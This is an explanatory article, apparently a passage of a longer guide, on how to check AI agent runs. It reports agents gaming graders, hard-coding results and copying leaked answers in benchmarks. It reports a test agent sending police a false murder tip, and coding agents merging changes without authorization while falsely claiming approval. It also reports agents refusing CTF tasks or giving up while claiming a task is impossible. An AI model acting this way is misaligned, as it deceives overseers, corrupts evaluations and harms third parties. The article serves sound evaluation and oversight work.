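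Some of the tests may also be at fault. Eight of the 50 tasks were not solved by any model, which Mehta attributes to bug reports whose obvious reading suggests the wrong fix. But OpenAI abandoned this benchmark partly because some of its tests reject correct patches, and Mehta accepts that the tests are imperfect. The true success rates could be somewhat higher than the table shows.

The study probably makes Gemini's failures look better than it should. Mehta calls them honest because the agent often submitted nothing. But in all five runs of one task, Gemini repeated the same search commands until it reached the 250-step limit and never edited a file. It got stuck, which is different from recognising that it couldn't solve the problem. The effect for the operator is the same, because a missing patch is easy to notice.

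Mehta used the remaining 750 runs to test whether a better prompt would help. In some, the agent had to state its understanding of the bug before editing anything. Claude's resolve rate went from 65.2% to 64.8%, and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. In others, GPT-5 had to write a failing test first, and its resolve rate was 44.0%. Mehta also looked for warning signs that can be checked without running the tests. Shorter runs were more often silent failures, but the correlation was only −0.26, so run length explains about 7% of the variation.

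Mehta agrees that no serious leaderboard ranks coding agents by how often they submit something, but argues that operators in production watch whether the agent finished because they rarely have a trustworthy test for each fix. That seems right, since a company that gives an agent a new bug usually doesn't have the answer key that a benchmark has.

### How monitoring records a run

Monitoring software commonly stores a run as a trace, which is a set of operations called spans. Each span has a name, start and end times, a status and the identifier of the span that started it, which lets the software draw the run as a tree. OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many monitoring products support, standardizes the span names in its conventions for generative AI. An "invoke_agent" span covers the agent's work. It contains a "chat" span for each call to the model and an "execute_tool" span for each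 tool call. Other fields hold the model's name, the amount of input and output text, the reason the model stopped and, if the operation failed, the type of error.

A span's status can be "unset", "OK" or "error". Unset is the default, and dashboards generally treat it as healthy, so a healthy status for most operations means only that no software reported a problem.

The conventions also have optional fields for the instructions, the messages, and the inputs and outputs of each tool. Operators often leave these fields off because they take up space and can contain personal data. Without them, a trace of the refund run would show that the agent sent an email and how long that took, but not the address. The conventions also let a grader attach its verdict to the trace, so the result of an independent check can be recorded there if somebody has built one. The conventions have changed often,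 so a buyer will learn more from a sample trace than from a vendor's statement that its product supports OpenTelemetry.

Recorded this way, every operation in the failed login looks healthy. The agent typed twice and clicked twice, the browser carried out all four actions, and the pages loaded. The last click was a mistake only because of what the first three actions had already achieved, which the status of a single span can't show. Omissions are even harder to see. If an agent never looks up a customer's identity, there is no span for the lookup, so there is no status to turn red.

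Conversely, a run can go well and still contain a failed command, as when a coding agent runs a test, sees it fail and then repairs the code. An operator who sets an alarm for every failed operation will spend a lot of time investigating good runs.

### How averages and sampling hide failed runs

Most dashboards plot an average over a window of time. Suppose an agent handles 20 runs a minute, and the dashboard's status light turns red if more than 5% of the past hour's runs ended in an error. The booking system goes down for two minutes, and every run in that time fails. The hour then contains 40 failures in 1,200 runs, or 3.3%, and the light stays green.

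A one-minute window would catch the outage, but it would also cause false alarms. If 1% of runs normally fail, two or more failures will fall in the same minute by chance about 24 times a day. Operators can reduce the problem by pairing a short window that has a high threshold with a long window that has a low one. No window helps with silent failures, because they are counted as successes in the average.

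Storing every trace is expensive, so many operators keep only a sample and lose the evidence of what happened in the other runs. With head sampling, the software decides at random whether to keep a trace when the run starts. With tail sampling, it waits until the run is over and applies rules, which typically keep every trace that contains an error, every unusually slow one and a small percentage of the rest. These rules suit an ordinary web service, where most failures raise an error or take too long. A silent failure does neither, so the software keeps its trace only if it falls within that small percentage.

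Suppose an agent has 10,000 runs a day, of which 100 end in an error and 500 are silent failures. The rules keep every trace with an error and 2% of the others. That leaves 100 traces with errors and about 198 without. About ten of those 198 are silent failures, and the traces of the other 490 or so silent failures are discarded.

That sample can still be used to estimate a rate. If someone checks all 198 traces, finds ten bad runs and multiplies by fifty, the estimate will be roughly right. But if a customer complains about a particular run that raised no error, there is a 98% chance that its trace no longer exists. The sample can also miss rare faults. If the agent sends an itinerary to a stranger in 20 runs a day, the sample will contain none of those runs on about two days in three. An operator can avoid this by keeping every trace in which the agent moved money, sent a message or changed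 a record, whether or not anything failed.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 an agent sent the police a false tip about a murder. The record survived, but nobody noticed it for ten weeks.

Anthropic had given the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the job of inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site that lists unsolved killings, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In the message, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the agent named the street and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description of a suspect.

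From the start, Anthropic had a record of the tip in its test logs, and the police had one in the site's tip records, where it was labelled as spam and went no further. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and published its account on 9 October. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

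An ordinary dashboard would probably have stayed green, because the website accepted the form, a successful submission raises no error, and the agent had done what looks like an example task on a web page. It is debatable whether the agent broke its instructions. Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. A false lead in a murder case is plainly harmful, but a program that checked the run against the specific items on that list might have passed it.

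Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incidents into four kinds, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. In this case, the minimal impact was partly luck, because the spam label that kept the tip from investigators was outside Anthropic's control. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

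An alarm triggered by the action itself would probably have worked sooner. The scaffold could have flagged every form the agent sent to a real website, without needing an error or a check on whether the contents were true. A person would have had to review the flagged forms, but that is far less work than reading every run.

### Testing a green light with bad runs

An operator can find out what a status light measures by feeding the system runs with known faults and seeing which ones turn the light red. The faults should cover all four meanings of success and the cases that none of the four will catch.

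| Planted fault | What should raise the alarm |
|---|---|
| Shut down the server behind one of the tools | The service's status code |
| Stop the scaffold halfway through a run | The run's final status |
| Block a website that the task needs | The agent's own report |
| Supply an outdated fare, so that the agent refunds the wrong amount | An independent check of the result |
| Replay a correct refund with no identity lookup | A check of the steps against the policy |
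| Ask for a repair that someone has already made | A check for unnecessary changes |
| Switch off the schedule | A count of expected runs |

Mehta gave agents the original bug reports for ten tasks in which the code had already been correctly fixed. Each of the four models had 50 runs and edited the correct code in at least 60% of them. GPT-5 did best, submitting no change in 40% of its runs. A monitor that counts patches would have recorded every unnecessary edit as a completed job.

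The planted runs should go through the same monitoring as real ones but act on a test copy of the company's systems, so that no false refund or message reaches anyone outside. The operator should mix them with good runs to count false alarms, without telling the people who watch the dashboard which are which. For each planted run, the operator records whether the light changed, how long it took a person to notice, and whether the trace was still available a week later. Under the 2% sampling rule above, there is about a two in three chance that none of 20 planted silent failures would leave a trace.

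A perfect result on a small test does not rule out a substantial miss rate. If the monitoring catches all 20 planted runs of one kind, it could still be missing up to 14% of such runs, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 60 planted runs, the limit falls to about 5%. These limits apply only to the kinds of failure that were planted.

A buyer can do a simple version of this check during a vendor's demonstration by asking the vendor to revoke the agent's access to one system the task needs, then start a run with the dashboard open. For a scheduled Claude task, Anthropic's documentation implies that the run will normally count as a success. If another vendor's dashboard also stays green, the buyer should ask where the failure appears and who at the company would have looked there.

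## Checking how the passing runs passed

Planted runs test the monitoring with faults the operator already knows about. The passing runs behind a vendor's accuracy figure may contain other faults, but people investigating an agent rarely recheck those runs because they start with its failures.

An agent can pass by doing the task as intended or by taking a shortcut that satisfies the grader without doing the task. It can also reach a correct result by a weak or forbidden process, as in the refund to a customer the agent never identified. The accuracy figure counts all of these passes equally.

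### Telling them apart in a transcript

| Kind of pass | What the transcript contains | In the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Done as intended | A lookup or calculation behind every fact in the result, and every required step in the right order | The agent matches the date of birth, finds the fare and refunds the card |
| Shortcut | A result taken from something that exists only in the test, or one that works only for the cases the grader checks | The agent finds the answer key on the test machine and copies the refund from it |
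| Weak or forbidden process | A missing, late or prohibited step, or no evidence that the result was right when the agent stopped | The agent refunds the right amount without an identity check |

A reviewer can look for a shortcut by working back from the final answer to the step where its content first appears. The $412 should first appear when the agent opens the reservation. If it first appears in a file of test answers, the run doesn't show whether the agent can find a fare. The reviewer can also ask whether the same steps would have produced the right refund if the grader had used a different booking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that its automated reviewer identified shortcuts more reliably when it also had each task's intended solution. The intended solution probably helps human reviewers too.

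A reviewer looking for a forbidden process can first list the steps the policy requires and those it prohibits, then open the transcript and check for each in order. Checking for a weak process means going to the point where the agent stopped and asking what it had seen by then that showed the result was right. A coding agent that edits a file and submits it without running anything has no such evidence, even if the patch is correct.

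A run that passes these checks was probably done as intended. Some runs fail more than one. For example, an agent that opens a prohibited folder and copies the answer has both taken a shortcut and broken a rule. The reviewer should record both, because removing the folder fixes the test but doesn't make the agent any less likely to open another prohibited folder.

### Shortcuts in published tests

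In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (October 2025; ICLR 2026), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The study covers 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. For the main analysis of behaviour, an LLM judge applied written rubrics to 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks. That is about 7.5% of the runs, so the findings below are not rates for the whole leaderboard.

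In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the agent came across the benchmark's answers online. Kapoor and colleagues list these as shortcuts, but in two of the three cases they describe individually, the agent saw the answer and did not use it. A reviewer who searches transcripts for leaked answers therefore has to keep reading to see where the final answer came from.

On two science benchmarks, some agents hard-coded results, writing plausible values straight into a program instead of computing them. One of the benchmarks asks the agent to rerun the code behind a published paper, and some agents guessed the paper's results or read them off the code without running it.

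Unsupported answers were a less dramatic problem but seem to have been much more common. Among the AssistantBench runs that succeeded, the judge flagged 44.7% because the agent had not looked up everything its answer relied on. The rubric's example is an agent that finds the closest bar and says it has wheelchair access without checking any source. Human reviewers checked 49 runs flagged under this rubric and agreed with 87% of the flags. Even if the true share is somewhat lower, a large minority of these passes relied partly on guesses. On the benchmark where agents rerun published code, the judge flagged 28.1% of successful runs for breaking an instruction, but those violations were much less serious because the rubric covered only the format of the final report.

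The most expensive discovery was a leak in the agents' inputs. The official code for tau-bench includes a scaffold that shows the agent worked examples before it starts. After spending about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold, Kapoor and colleagues found that the examples included tasks from the test itself, and they threw out every result. An auditor could have read all the agents' steps in those runs and found nothing wrong. Comparing the instructions in a single transcript with the test questions would have exposed the leak, and anyone can do that before paying for the full evaluation.

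CAISI searched its own old transcripts and published the results in late 2025. Hamin and Edelman, who introduce the work, divide the cases into solution contamination, where the agent finds information that gives the answer away, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the scoring. On SWE-bench Verified, agents looked up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of runs and passed by means such as disabling a check in another 0.2%. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, agents found published solutions in 0.3% of runs. The highest figure, 4.8%, came from an internal version of CVE-Bench, where some agents overwhelmed the server instead of exploiting the particular software flaw the task required.

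These figures are minimums, because people confirmed every successful case but the search may have missed others. They are also shares of all runs, while a buyer needs to know what share of the passing runs used a shortcut. If an agent passes 20% of its runs, and 4.8% of all its runs pass by a shortcut, then 24% of its passes are shortcuts.

CAISI also found that failed attempts at shortcuts were much more common than successful ones. Every model tested on Cybench tried to guess the secret answer at least once, and none of the guesses worked. These attempts rightly don't affect the accuracy figure, but they are a warning about what the agent may do when a guess can succeed.

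Newer models still take shortcuts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that its capability tests for an early 2026 assessment turned up more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. This figure is a count, so it can't be compared with CAISI's percentages.

METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon" ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating attempts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. A time horizon is roughly the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. METR did not consider any of the estimates reliable.

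It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic altered common coding tests so that models could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally passed more often. But The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found no clear link in its hacking evaluations in July 2026. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and AISI thinks that training methods matter a great deal. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how often it cheats, and a buyer would learn more from the rate for that particular model.

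### Scoring the steps of 1,136 passing runs

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well an agent worked on the way to a pass, which is harder to pin down than whether it took a shortcut. They collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all using the OpenHands scaffold. Their method needs at least five passing runs of a task, which left 47 tasks with 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

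A program first labels each action as exploring the code, changing it, checking the change or bookkeeping. The label depends on what came before, so opening a test file counts as exploring if the agent hasn't changed anything yet but can count as checking later. The program then merges passing runs of the same task into a map. Runs share a path while they take equivalent steps, and the map forks where they diverge. Finally, the program scores each run out of 100 by comparing it with a map made from other runs.

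| Component | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25 | Taking the steps on the closest route in the map |
| Coherence | 25 | Moving forward from exploring to changing to checking, with few reversals or blind retries |
| Stage completeness | 18 | Including each kind of step that the map contains |
| Workflow similarity | 12 | Going through the kinds of step in a similar order |
| Structural alignment | 10 | Matching individual steps in roughly the map's order |
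| Outcome | 10 | Passing the tests |

The program calculates coherence by multiplying the share of moves between phases that go forward by the share of transitions that are not blind retries, in which the agent repeats much the same action. Suppose a run moves forward six times and backward twice, and three of its twelve transitions are blind retries. The program multiplies 6/8 by 9/12 to get 0.56, which earns about 14 of the 25 points.

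Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run "ideal" if it scores 70 or more, "solid" from 47 up to 70, and "lucky" below 47. They found 229 ideal runs (20.2%), 785 solid ones (69.1%) and 122 lucky ones (10.7%). The boundaries are partly arbitrary, because the researchers chose 70 as a convention and took 47 from the line that best separated passes from failures on a different combination of measures from the one used here. The 10.7% is therefore a rough indication of how many passes had a weak process.

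The program also sorts the lucky runs into five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Runs | Average steps | Runs with no checking | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | 35.6 | 40% | Repeated similar attempts until one worked |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | 12.1 | 44% | Made a partial fix that the tests accepted |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 3.2 | 100% | Made a quick fix and stopped |
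| Different but valid | 15 | 15.5 | 13% | Solved the task by a route missing from the map |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 | 20% | Wandered through the code at length |

"Lucky" covers very different things here. Brute force, unverified fixes and excessive exploration are weak processes in the sense used above. An incomplete fix is closer to a shortcut, since the grader passed unfinished work, though the agent may not have intended that. However, the program labels a patch incomplete largely because the run overlaps little with the changes on the map, so a complete but unusual fix could get the same label.

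One task produced 16 of the 122 lucky runs. In the detailed accounts of that task, GPT-5.3-Codex passed after writing a script to reproduce the bug, and GPT-4.1 passed after 34 steps of reading and searching, both without editing the project's source code. Since some of SWE-bench's tests fail until someone fixes the bug, an unchanged project shouldn't pass. Either the analysis missed the edits or the tests on this task don't require the fix. If the tests are the problem, the grader is at fault, and calling these agents lucky hides that.

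Other cases are easier to interpret. In a run on the web framework Django, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix and ran the relevant tests successfully at step 43. It then took another 57 steps, mostly rereading the same directories. The whole run used 2.6 million tokens (the units of text providers charge for). All five cases of excessive exploration came from GPT-4.1, while 17 of the 19 unverified fixes came from Claude Opus 4.6. An operator could address the unverified fixes by having the scaffold reject any patch submitted without a test run.

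### How the ranking of models changes

Sahoo and colleagues also ranked the models by the average quality of their passing runs, and all eight changed rank. Opus 4.6 fell from third by pass rate to sixth by quality, while GPT-4o rose from last to third. The quality ranking stayed the same when they looked only at the 22 tasks that every model had solved at least once, so GPT-4o did not rise simply by passing the easier tasks.

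The last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of all runs that passed without being lucky.

| Model | Pass rate | Quality of passes | Lucky share of passes | Passed and not lucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 66.2 | 0.5% | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 67.4 | 1.0% | 85.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 56.7 | 18.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 56.1 | 19.4% | 52.1% |
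| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 54.7 | 23.2% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 58.3 | 15.3% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 59.2 | 7.6% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 63.4 | 4.1% | 33.5% |

Ranking the models by this measure gives almost the same order as ranking them by pass rate. Only GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 2.5 Pro swap places, and they are less than a point apart. GPT-4o works tidily when it succeeds, but it fails about two-thirds of the time, so its quality score alone is a poor reason to choose it. The sizes of the gaps do change. Opus 4.6 trails Opus 4.5 by about 11 points on pass rate and by about 25 once the lucky runs are removed. These are all older models, and the figures are more useful for demonstrating the method than for deciding what to buy.

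### Whether an unusual path is a fault

In the AgentLens score, 65 of the 100 points reward resemblance to other passing runs. The other 35 are for coherence and for passing. An agent that finds a better route than those earlier runs will lose many of the 65 points.

The researchers know this. They describe about 53% of the passing runs as efficient but atypical, meaning the agent worked in a sensible order but took few of the steps on the map. Most of these runs still count as solid because of their order. However, the 15 "different but valid" runs were classed as lucky. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug, fixed it and tested the fix, but the run was classed this way because its solution resembled none of the others. Without these 15 runs, the lucky rate is 9.4%. When the researchers rebuilt the maps from a different selection of runs, the rate was 8.3%.

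A good run can take a messy path. Loops in which the agent went back over earlier work appeared in 47.6% of the ideal runs but only 18.0% of the lucky ones, partly because ideal runs tend to be longer and more thorough. Runs with unverified fixes contain no wasted steps. An auditor who judges runs by tidiness would therefore approve one that stopped after three steps without testing its fix, and question one that tested its work and found a mistake.

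Developers who write tests for agents run into the same problem. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises them not to enforce a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks, because the agent may take an unexpected but entirely correct route. It recommends looser checks, which still examine the agent's steps to see whether they solved the problem "successfully and safely".

An unusual path is therefore a reason to read the run more closely, but it's not a fault in itself. Before marking a run down, a reviewer should be able to point to a step and explain how it broke a rule, left the result unsupported, or created a cost or risk that the task didn't call for. For example, it's fine for an agent to check a customer's identity before opening the reservation when most runs do it afterwards, but checking it after the refund breaks the policy, even if most runs do that.

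### Asking maintainers to review passing patches

Reading the steps won't reveal every bad pass, because an agent can work methodically and still produce something the customer would reject. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), Parker Whitfill and three colleagues asked maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review patches as if they were new submissions. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it into main means accepting it into the official code.

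Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 tasks, along with 47 of the original human patches, without being told which were which. The projects had already merged all the human patches, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree, or standards change, so it would be unfair to expect maintainers to accept every agent patch.

The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores. The result was similar when the researchers counted any patch that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so minor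 flaws don't fully explain the gap.

Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, even though they had passed the tests. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Whether this second group counts as done as intended depends on how the buyer will use the code. A company that will maintain it for ten years has more reason to care about style than someone who needs a script for one afternoon.

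Studies that looked only for incorrect patches found far fewer problems among passing patches than METR did. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one that found 7.8% of passing patches incorrect, on average, across three systems on SWE-bench Verified. Another study examined 251 patches by an early agent built on GPT-4 and found that 12.75% were incorrect but had passed the tests. These figures differ from METR's mostly because the standard was different, since maintainers may reject a correct patch.

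METR's study shows that a buyer can't assume from a 60% score on this benchmark that 60% of the agent's patches will be usable without changes. METR does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally use. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

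### Whether only the outcome matters

Many engineers would object that most of this is irrelevant. Companies buy agents for results, so if the bug is fixed or the refund is correct, it hardly matters how the agent got there. Reading transcripts also costs money, and marking agents down for their methods may push developers to build agents that imitate the usual route when a better one exists.

This objection is right when the buyer only wants the result and can check it well. If an agent finds a mathematical proof and a proof-checking program accepts it, the 400 failed attempts before it don't matter. The same is true of a brute-force software patch if the agent worked on an isolated copy of the code and the company's tests are thorough. But the buyer has to check every result this way in real use, not just the results in the vendor's test.

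An accuracy figure, by contrast, is useful to the airline only for predicting how the agent will treat real customers, since the 50 refunds it measures went to simulated ones. Shortcuts make that prediction unreliable because they usually depend on something the real job lacks, such as a published answer. CAISI points out that they also make comparisons unfair, since a model that does the task as intended can score lower than one that doesn't. CAISI therefore defines cheating by what the evaluator meant to measure, regardless of whether the model understood that it was doing anything wrong.

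Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 test tasks, eight of them by shortcuts. On similar work with no shortcuts available, its expected accuracy is between 72% and 80%, depending on how many of the eight it could have done properly. The transcripts can't show that number, but a tester can estimate it by closing the loopholes and running those eight tasks again. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an agent whose score had improved because the model could avoid a defect in the test software. Once an engineer repaired the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

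The case against a weak process is less certain, because a careless agent may keep getting the right answer. In the leaderboard study, runs in which the agent checked its work succeeded more often than runs in which it didn't, by 76.7% to 55.3% on AssistantBench and by 50.2% to 26.9% on SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks. On the benchmark that reruns published code, the difference was only 30.0% to 26.5%. These are correlations, and agents may find it easier to check their work on tasks they would have passed anyway. Running the same task several more times is the most direct way to find out whether a pass was lucky. If an agent skips its tests and still passes ten times out of ten, its process is a minor concern on that task, though it may matter more on harder ones.

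Using a forbidden process is a problem even for someone who cares only about outcomes, because the grader measures only some outcomes and can miss others, such as a stranger receiving Dana Holt's itinerary. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes coding agents in real use that merged changes without authorization and falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved them. The code may have worked, but the company had lost control over what went into its product.

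Whether a run contains a shortcut can depend on the purpose of the test. On CVE-Bench, an agent that overwhelms the server has not shown that it can exploit the flaw it was given, so the pass is misleading for anyone measuring that skill. But the same run is a genuine success for a security team that wants to know whether an agent could take the server offline.

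## Checking what the failing runs contain

The score records every failing run as a zero, but failing runs are as varied as passing ones, and each kind of failure calls for a different decision. The agent may have been unable to do the task, refused it or given up on it. A tool may have broken, or the answer key may have been wrong. In the worst case, the agent did something harmful.

| Cause of the zero | What the transcript contains | What to do about it |
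|---|---|---|
| Inability | Working tools and a fair attempt, but a wrong result | Keep such tasks with staff or choose another agent |
| Refusal | A message declining the task, or a notice from the model provider's filter | Find out whether the agent would also refuse real requests |
| Giving up | A claim that the task is impossible, or a request for help, with time left | Change the instructions or send these cases to a person |
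| Broken tool | Error messages, missing files or a crashed browser | Repair the tool and run the test again |
| Faulty task | Steps that follow the policy, and an answer key that doesn't | Correct or remove the task and recalculate every agent's score |
| Harmful act | A payment on the wrong card or a deleted record | Block the action before the agent gets real access |

A run can fail from a combination of causes. An agent whose refund tool keeps failing may give up, or it may try something worse, such as cancelling the booking to force a refund.

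The mix of causes depends heavily on the test. *Proof of Time* (2026), which tests how well agents judge scientific ideas, attributes 37.7% of wrong runs to reasoning errors and 36.3% to retrieval or tool failures. The agent stopped too early in another 8.6% and broke a formatting rule or other constraint in 7.5%.

Sometimes runs fail mainly because the request is unclear. In *Buildrix*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave agents real building-engineering jobs, worded as engineers had first described them. Of 120 failed runs, they attributed 101 to unclear requirements, 15 to the computing environment and only four to the agent. When they clarified the requests, the success rate rose from 5% to 76%, and the agent was at fault in 19 of the 30 remaining failures. The clarification process also covered the scoring criteria, which may explain some of the gain. Even so, a buyer who saw only the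 5% figure would probably have rejected agents that could do most of the jobs when the requests were clear.

### Refusals and resignations in the AISI study

The AISI study of 6,390 transcripts is a good example of how to find refusals and resignations. Nine models each made ten attempts at 71 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent must break into a system or program and find a hidden string of text (the flag). The models came from two developers, which AISI calls A and B, and were all on the market by May 2025. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, used 2.5 million tokens or filled its context window. An agent could therefore keep refusing until it hit a limit, and the attempt would be scored like any other failure.

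The researchers first read a sample of failing transcripts from ten tasks. Models B4 and B5 sometimes refused outright, while other models tried the task and then stopped. The researchers then measured how common this was.

Counting the messages in each transcript revealed the worst case. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, but about 30% of B4's had roughly 800. In those, 95% of the model's messages apologized in some form for not complying, and it usually typed these apologies into the tool for submitting flags. B4 called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

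A keyword search then found a standard refusal in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's. It also found a notice about the provider's usage policy in 31% of B5's. According to AISI's shorter summary, one agent refused in 10% of attempts and another triggered the provider's policy filter in 30%. These results differ slightly from those in the full study, which is the better source because it breaks the figures down by model.

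Giving up is harder to search for because it has no standard wording. The researchers had GPT-4.1 read the agents' messages one at a time and mark any that meant something like "the task can't be solved with the information provided". On ten tasks that no model solved, B1, B2 and B3 made such statements, asked for more information or told the user what to do in 20–60% of their messages. A1, B2 and B3 also tended to stop calling tools when their messages grew long. A4 and B5, the newest models from each developer, almost never gave up in this way.

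One of A1's resignations opened with "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration" and said that A1 had no access to the program files it needed. A reviewer should check whether the files were missing, to tell whether the score of zero came from a fault in the test or from the agent giving up.

Newer agents also submit work they have reason to think is wrong. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) classifies more than 3,600 failing runs and describes Claude submitting an empty result for a database task after reasoning that the task was impossible. On coding tasks, agents typically submitted again after seeing failed tests. The empty result and the faulty code both score zero, but a person would notice the empty result much more easily.

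Refusals make a pass rate hard to interpret. Suppose an agent passes 35% of its runs, refuses 30% and fails the other 35%. It passed half of the runs it attempted, but it might not have passed half of the ones it refused. If it had attempted them all, its pass rate could have been anywhere from 35% to 65%. A company whose customers will meet the same refusals should plan for a 35% pass rate. Someone assessing how dangerous the model could be should take the possibility of 65% seriously, since a determined user might get round the refusals. AISI concluded that it couldn't comment on whether B4 could solve the tasks it never attempted.

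### Broken tools and strict graders

In the leaderboard study described above, Kapoor and colleagues found that roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks involved at least one environmental barrier, such as a crashed browser, an unavailable file or a missing software package.

On two of the three benchmarks, even passing runs almost always contained at least one failed tool call, so barriers did not necessarily cause 40% of the failures. An auditor who finds an error message in a failing run should check how often the same error appears in passing runs. If it is about as common there, it probably wasn't the cause.

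On AssistantBench and the benchmark that reruns published code, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction in over 60% of failed tasks. Some of these agents may have done the work but reported it in the wrong form. Agents also lost marks for being cautious. On AssistantBench, which has an instruction not to guess, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even though it had found the information it needed.

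Graders can be too strict or broken. Kirgis and colleagues cite a grader for the rerun benchmark that accepted too narrow a range of numbers and understated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software and research tasks, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 16%.

Rerunning only the failed tasks after repairing such a fault overstates how much the repair helped. An agent that passes each task half the time will pass about half of its failed tasks on a second attempt, even without the repair. The tester should rerun the passing tasks too, or run the failed ones both with and without the repair.

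### The faulty half of tau-bench Airline

Sometimes an agent does the right thing but is marked as failing because the answer key is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues searched transcripts from 13 models on tau-bench Airline for such cases. They started with two warning signs: tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. The second sign is useful because a more capable agent is presumably more likely to follow the policy exactly, and will then fail if the answer key contradicts the policy.

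The researchers used what they found to write a rubric for failing runs. A reviewer using it first checks whether the agent followed the policy and reasonably did what the customer wanted. If so, the reviewer checks whether the answer key contradicts the policy or the database, or whether the customer's request has more than one reasonable reading. A task counts as faulty only if such a problem is the best explanation for the failure. Two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied the rubric, and the researchers then checked each task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks.

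| Kind of error | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key breaks the policy | 9 | The key cancels a basic economy ticket that doesn't meet the conditions for cancelling |
| The instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The simulated customer wants to cancel a reservation, but the instructions don't specify which |
| The database, a tool or the grader is wrong | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

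Without the faulty tasks, which made up half of the test, the agents' average pass^5 (the chance that all five runs of a task pass) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the faulty tasks must therefore have been about 1.6%.

The evidence that the tasks were faulty is the specific error the researchers give for each one, along with an audit by another team. The rise alone is not evidence, because removing any 25 tasks that agents almost never pass five times in a row would roughly double the average, and the researchers had begun their search among tasks with low pass rates.

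That audit is *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which found the 24 faulty tasks mentioned earlier. Kirgis and colleagues discovered it only after finishing their own analysis. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, flagging the same 20 and clearing the same 21. In one case from *SABER*, the policy allows compensation for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wants neither, but the answer key includes a $150 certificate, so an agent can pass by issuing it and gets a zero for correctly refusing.

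The LLM judges were less discriminating than the people. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 12 that the researchers considered sound, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 9 that they considered sound. Removing every task that GPT-5 flagged would have left only 15.

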